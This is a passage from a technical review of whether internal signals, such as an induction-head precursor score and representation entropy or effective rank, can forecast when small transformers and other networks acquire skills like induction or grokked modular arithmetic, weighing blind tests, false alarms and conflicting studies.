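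He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. He also trained 15 models that couldn't acquire the skill. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, so they had nothing to learn the skill from. Five had only a single layer, and the two-step mechanism needs more than one.

The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training up to that point, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm never went off in the 15 blocked models. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to give the best result, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps.

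Howe used the first 15 models to set the width of a 90% interval around his forecast. The resulting 300-step interval contained the event in all of the other 15 models. A constant forecast of step 6,525, the middle of the observed range, would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Without any signal, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 models, so the precursor narrowed it by a factor of nearly six. This is a real improvement, but the constant forecast was already accurate to within about 15%. Howe acknowledges that the variation between seeds was modest.

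He then froze the rule, published it and applied it once to each of two new settings:

| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First blind test | wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Second blind test | a different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

### A language built to fool the rule

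By this point the alarm had not gone off in any of 21 blocked models, which would normally rule out a false-alarm rate above 13%. But Howe had noticed that it didn't go off because these models never formed a previous-token head. In his first languages, attention to the previous token was useful only where passages repeated, and the blocked models were trained without repetition.

He therefore built a *trap language* in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. He predicted that the head would now form in every model, including those that couldn't learn induction. The alarm went off in all 10 models blocked from learning induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. The 13% limit was correct for the kind of failure he had tested earlier, but it didn't apply to this kind.

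A combined rule solved the problem by requiring the previous-token score and an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour to appear at the same evaluation. Neither was reliable alone, since the behavioural sign also appeared briefly and too early in 2 of the 10 models that learned induction. The combined rule, which Howe had also fixed before the test, gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked models. It correctly predicted the order in which the 10 successful models learned induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all 33 blocked models in his study, the rule gave no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 9%. This limit again applies only to failures like these.

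In a further experiment, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between alarm and event, so the fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the step of the alarm was a fairly constant fraction of the step of the event, with a median of 0.843. He replaced the fixed offset with a multiplier, predicting that the event would occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This version passed a third blind test at a new learning rate, with all 5 events inside the interval.

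The multiplier is more robust than the fixed rule but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a 1,375-step interval, from 6,105 to 7,480. The fixed rule's interval is 300 steps wide, and all 30 original models learned the skill within a range of 1,750 steps, which is not much wider than the multiplier's interval. The multiplier's advantage over a constant forecast is that it can be used in a new setting, where there is no previous run to take the constant from. Howe can't yet explain why the fraction is about 0.84.

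Howe documents his evidence unusually well for this field and lists the tests that his rules and predictions failed. However, the registrations are dated entries in his own public code repository, and no outside body holds them. The work covers one skill in very small models, and no other group has repeated it.

His successful signal is also not an entropy and, unlike entropy, it depends on knowing which circuit the skill requires. But the trap language worked by separating the circuit from the skill, and entropy should be more prone to this kind of error because it doesn't identify any circuit and many kinds of learning can change it.

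### From small models to large training runs

Howe also looked for the precursor in published checkpoints of larger models. In five series of Pythia models, the previous-token score was already high after 1.07 billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent. Both the induction head and the skill appeared by the next checkpoint he examined. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens and the skill was not, but the next checkpoint came at 21 billion, so the lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens. The precursor came first in these models, but their checkpoints are too far apart to test a forecast.

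Another limitation is that all five Pythia series acquired induction at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens, and shared the same batch size and context length. In *Predicting the formation of induction heads*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) forecast the timing from settings like these and from the statistics of the training text, without looking inside the network. For a developer who changes the training setup between models, such a formula may be a harder baseline for internal signals to beat than a constant prediction.

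The largest obstacle to using such alarms on frontier models is the shortage of comparison runs. A developer normally trains a model of a given size once, so there is no group of seeds to calibrate an interval from and no run in which the capability doesn't develop. Howe suggests developers deliberately train blocked models, by removing the data a skill requires or changing the architecture so that the skill can't form. They would also need traps, in which the precursor is useful for some other purpose. He thinks this is possible in principle at any scale. It would be most practical on smaller models, but the forecast would then depend on the signal behaving the same way in the large one.

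For most capabilities that worry developers, nobody has yet identified a precursor circuit to monitor. Researchers could still apply Howe's scoring rules to entropy. They would need to fix the definitions of entropy and collapse, set a threshold before testing, collect at least 59 varied failures to support a false-alarm rate below 5%, and compare entropy with both the loss and a constant forecast.

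## Whether one signal holds across tasks, architectures and runs

A general warning signal would have to change in the same direction, and at the same stage, whenever a network is about to gain an ability. The studies of entropy and related measures disagree on both points, and three more add to the disagreement. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) measure the weights of networks that learn modular arithmetic. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that learns to play several Atari games.

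| Study | Object measured | Change | Timing relative to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | activations of small transformers | gradual fall | before test accuracy reaches 99% |
| Truong | embedding weights | fall | continues for 10,000 steps or more afterwards |
| Mehendale and Chopra | weights inside a transformer | fall | steepest about 900 steps afterwards |
| DeMoss and colleagues | compressed size of the weights | rise, then fall | falls during the gain |
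| Clauw and colleagues | synergy between groups of neurons | rise, then fall | peaks before the gain, falls during it |
| Billa | activations on one task's prompts | brief fall, then recovery | first 1,000 steps, well before most hard tasks |
| Li and colleagues | activations on general text | fall, rise, fall | last fall overlaps with gains on quiz questions |
| *One Model for All Tasks* | activations of a game-playing agent | fall | performance gets worse at the same time |

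### Several changes called collapse

In these studies, "collapse" can mean a gradual fall before grokking, a brief dip at the start of training, or a contraction late in language-model training. An alarm built for one would misfire on another. Truong and colleagues' rule raises an alarm when normalised entropy drops by more than 0.05. In the Pythia models that Billa measured, effective rank fell by at least half within the first 256 steps, and at a width of 1,024, halving it lowers normalised entropy by 0.10. The alarm could therefore go off at the start of every run, whatever the model later learned.

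*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) uses the word in yet another sense, for representations that all point in nearly the same direction. In OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine similarity between representations was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. If all the representations have the same length, a similarity of 0.93 means that a shared component makes up 93% of their squared length.

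If the activations are not centred, such a component can produce what looks like a dip and recovery in effective rank. Suppose the rest of the squared length is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The effective rank computed from the eigenvalues is then 1.8 at a similarity of 0.93 and 27 at a similarity of 0.43. With centring, it is 100 in both cases.

A fall can also accompany worsening performance. *One Model for All Tasks* reports that the effective rank of its agent's activations declined as performance collapsed, and interprets low rank as a loss of the varied features that an agent needs for many tasks. Expecting progress after a fall, as in grokking, would have been wrong here.

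Even the depth of a collapse may reveal little about the task. Billa suggests that the lowest rank reflects the number of dimensions a task requires. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) tested a similar idea on 2,268 synthetic models, with target tasks of ranks from 1 to 64. The correlation between a task's rank and the lowest effective rank of the representations was 0.004 (p = 0.85). The paper attributes the low point to the network's depth and the geometry of its activations. Its networks differ from Billa's, so it doesn't refute his explanation, but it shows that a collapse can be equally deep for simple and complicated tasks.

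### Measuring too early

Researchers sometimes measure a network's effective rank at the moment of grokking to describe the solution it has found. Truong, also the first author of the paper on spectral entropy, tested whether this value describes the fully trained network.

The main experiments used multilayer perceptrons trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six seeds per setting. Truong held the overall size of the weights fixed throughout each run, at 1 to 1.4 times the size that ordinary training reaches at grokking. Grokking was defined as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%, but training continued to step 200,000. Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix. This matrix holds 128 learned numbers for each of the 59 symbols, so its effective rank could not go much above 59.

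| Weight budget, addition | Rank at grokking | Rank after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Budgets that grok fastest | about 50 | about 7 |
| Budget that groks slowest | about 10 | about 4 |

The rank kept falling long after grokking at every budget where the network generalised fully. Truong reports that the early value was three to five times too high, with a median of 3.3, although the rounded figures in the last two rows give ratios of 7 and 2.5. The networks took a median of 18,000 more steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication to complete 90% of the remaining fall, about as long as they had taken to grok.

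Early measurements also don't show which networks will compress. At grokking, the runs with budgets of 1.00 and 1.05 had almost the same effective rank, but only the second went on to compress. Truong adds that measuring early can reverse the order of settings, because the run at 1.00 had a slightly lower effective rank than the run at 1.05 at grokking and a far higher one at the end. This reversal involves only one neighbouring pair, whose effective ranks differed by two at grokking. The order across all the budgets hardly changed, with a rank correlation between budget and effective rank of about −0.97 at grokking and −1.0 after long training.

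The run at 1.00 levelled off near 99% test accuracy, and Truong excludes it from the main statistics because it never reached 100%. But Truong and colleagues count a network as having grokked at 99%, so a network can apparently come very close to that standard while its embedding stays near full rank.

The overstatement also occurs with ordinary weight decay and in transformers. With weight decay, the median rank fell from 37 at grokking to 18 on addition and from 23 to 3 on parity. In one-layer transformers, the early value was too high by a smaller factor, about 1.3 to 1.5, in the embedding and output weights, and Truong saw the same effect in the activations. Truong also cites a 2022 workshop paper by Brown and colleagues, who found that the dimension of last-layer activations rose briefly as generalisation began and then dropped below its earlier level.

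Other relationships changed with the set-up. In the perceptrons, a larger weight budget led to a lower final rank every time. Under ordinary weight decay, stronger regularisation led to a higher final rank on the arithmetic tasks. In the transformers, the budget had no clear relation to the final rank of the embedding (correlation 0.14), but a larger budget went with a higher final rank in the activations (0.82). Truong had hoped for a general law but reports that it failed. Even the "final" rank can be temporary. Some perceptrons grokked at a rank of about 22, stayed there for a long time, and then dropped to about 4.

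Layer normalisation, which rescales activations and is a standard part of language models, may be the architectural difference that matters most for a monitor. In transformers without it, 87% of the total fall in embedding rank had happened by the time of grokking, compared with only 25% in transformers with it. The difference does not seem to arise because normalisation makes the size of the embedding irrelevant. When Truong added only a rescaling of the embedding, in a test fixed in advance, 90% of the fall still came before grokking. These experiments used few seeds and measured weights rather than activations. If activation entropy behaves similarly, an alarm tuned on networks without layer normalisation could go off much too late in networks that have it.

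The audit undermines comparisons between finished solutions that rely on measurements taken at grokking. The normalised entropy threshold of 0.609 is such a measurement, so it may describe a moment in training more than the network's final solution. But an alarm only requires the entropy to pass a certain level at a predictable time before the gain, and the audit doesn't rule that out. Truong also doesn't claim that any published study reached a reversed conclusion by measuring too early.

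### Before the gain or during it

Mehendale and Chopra timed the fall more precisely by saving a checkpoint every 250 steps as one-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training equations by step 250, but the step at which they reached 95% test accuracy ranged from 6,500 to 21,000.

The effective rank of the tracked weights fell twice. Weight decay alone caused the first fall. It removed 0.1% of every weight per step, which left 2% of each weight's initial value after 4,000 steps, and it lowered the rank to about 60% of its starting value whether or not the network later grokked. The second fall began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, when test accuracy had already risen to 34% on average, and was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

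Entropy may not signal generalisation any earlier than test accuracy does. Truong and colleagues report a drop in entropy about 1,020 steps before test accuracy reaches 99%. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, test accuracy took about 740 to 960 steps to rise from about 60% to 95%. If accuracy rose as gradually in Truong and colleagues' experiment, anyone watching the test set could already see that the network was generalising when the entropy dropped. The two studies measured different objects, so settling this would require measuring activation entropy and the whole accuracy curve in the same runs.

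Mehendale and Chopra also included networks that memorised without generalising. After step 4,000, the rank fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that didn't. The size of the fall separates the two groups, but most of the difference appears after the outcome is known. A measure of how wave-like the weights are rose before grokking, but it also rose in all seven transformers that didn't grok and in all five perceptrons trained on random labels. It would therefore have been no more useful as an alarm than the spectral probe that failed Howe's confirmation test.

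Finally, they restricted the weights to low rank from the start. The finished transformers needed only about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds the perceptron block. Limiting this matrix to 32 directions barely changed the average grokking time, which was 14,350 steps compared with 14,100. Tighter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable, and limits on the embedding matrix prevented it in 15 of 20 runs.

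To limit the matrix's rank, they factored it into a product of two others. In perceptrons, factoring made grokking seven to eight times faster even when the matrix kept its full rank. Without a control for factoring, they would have attributed the speed-up to low rank. Kazanskii's penalty on dimensionality had no comparable control.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

When runs have the same size, data and settings, a signal is useful only if it predicts which of them will learn a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment that trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size, so someone who trained only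 one model per size could see a sudden jump when a successful run followed an unsuccessful one.

The same split appeared in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Researchers replaced its last layer with random weights and continued training with 80 seeds on news text, of which 10% was material for the MMLU exam. Some models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. Continuous scores on the exam also formed two groups. The distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the loss couldn't be used to tell which models had learned the format.

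An experiment on grammar is an even harder case for an entropy alarm. Networks learned to turn statements into questions, and every training question was consistent with two rules. One rule uses the structure of the sentence, as English does, and the other uses only word order. Most of the six-layer models learned the structural rule and scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Others learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. Nobody reported the models' entropy, but both groups had learned a systematic rule, so it could have fallen in both. The perceptron whose entropy fell without grokking also shows that concentrated activity can be useless for the task.

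Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the difference inside the network. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a list of numbers, then the beginning of the same list again, and had to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

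The probability of the right answer typically jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention patterns on either side of the jump:

1. They recorded where each attention head looked in the later checkpoint.
2. They copied one head's pattern at a time into the earlier checkpoint, leaving its other weights alone.
3. They measured how much each copy raised the probability of the right answer.
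4. They picked up to 16 heads with the largest effects and copied their patterns together.

Copying these patterns brought out most of the ability in the earlier checkpoint. Two of the heads had at first attended almost evenly to the whole text. One later developed a previous-token pattern and the other a copying pattern, much like the pair of heads that induction requires. This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and the checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the ability could have appeared much earlier. It also covers only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

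### A small change in a large average

Whether a layer's entropy could register such a change depends on how much of the layer's variance it affects. Suppose the variance spreads equally over 100 directions and a new skill adds one direction of its own:

| Share of variance in the new direction | Effective rank of the layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100.3 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 87 |

General text rarely calls for any one skill, so a new skill's share would probably be small, and the change in effective rank would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations between checkpoints. Prompts that all require the skill could raise its share enough to make the change visible. But the effective rank would then fall, whereas on general text it would rise slightly, so the direction of the change could depend on the prompts.

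A task-specific probe set can also miss a new direction if every prompt activates it equally, because the direction then has no variance across prompts and centring removes it. The prompts have to use the skill in different ways, for example by requiring the model to copy different tokens.

Using task-specific prompts for logical deduction, Billa found nearly the same early dip in the Pythia model that learned the task and in the one that failed. When sorted by effective rank, his seven other prompt sets fell in the same order in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and in nearly the same order in the model with 2.8 billion. The prompts may therefore largely determine the effective rank. One set had only 16 prompts, so if each supplies one representation, its effective rank can't exceed 16 in any model.

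Baherwani and colleagues tracked a more local measure, the entropy of individual attention heads, in a one-layer transformer with eight heads. The input was 16 bits, and each of the 16 output bits depended on whether three particular input bits held an odd or even number of ones. The network learned the output bits at different times, each with a sudden drop in loss. At one of these drops, the entropy of two heads fell sharply.

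Averaging would hide most of this. Suppose that, for one output bit, two heads switch from attending evenly to all 16 input bits to attending evenly to the correct three. Their entropy for that bit falls from 2.77 to 1.10, but the average over all eight heads and 16 output bits falls only from 2.77 to 2.75.

Watching every head separately would avoid the dilution but create other problems. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, any of which could cause a false alarm. Many heads also come to attend mainly to the first token of a text, which lowers their attention entropy without providing an obvious skill. Baherwani and colleagues had to remove such heads from their analysis. In their example, the entropy also fell at the same time as the loss, so the drop showed where the change occurred but gave no advance warning of it.

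### Grokking without a neural network, and generalisation that disappears

Grokking in linear regression already showed that representation entropy can't be a universal sign. Truong and colleagues cite another case, in which Mallinar and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on modular arithmetic with a *recursive feature machine*. This is a kernel method, which compares a new input with the training inputs to predict its answer. After each fit, the method works out which combinations of input features affect its predictions most, gives them more weight in the comparison, and fits again. It uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. According to Truong and colleagues, Mallinar and colleagues proved that the method can learn features that do the same kind of wave-based calculation that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer.

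The method keeps a matrix of feature weights, and one could compute the entropy of that matrix's spectrum. Truong and colleagues leave this for future work and limit their claim to neural networks. This limit matters little to a developer who trains only neural networks.

Generalisation can also disappear later in training. According to Truong and colleagues, Prakash and Martin trained networks for about ten million steps and found that test accuracy can eventually fall to chance while training accuracy stays perfect, a collapse they call *anti-grokking*. The long runs in Truong's audit lasted 200,000 steps, only 2% as long, so the values at the end of those runs may also change with more training.

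Prakash and Martin compared several measures, including the size of the weights, the sparsity of activations and an entropy of the weights, and found that some did not reveal the late collapse. Truong and colleagues ended their experiments well before this stage, so it is unknown whether activation entropy would rise again or stay low as the network lost its ability.
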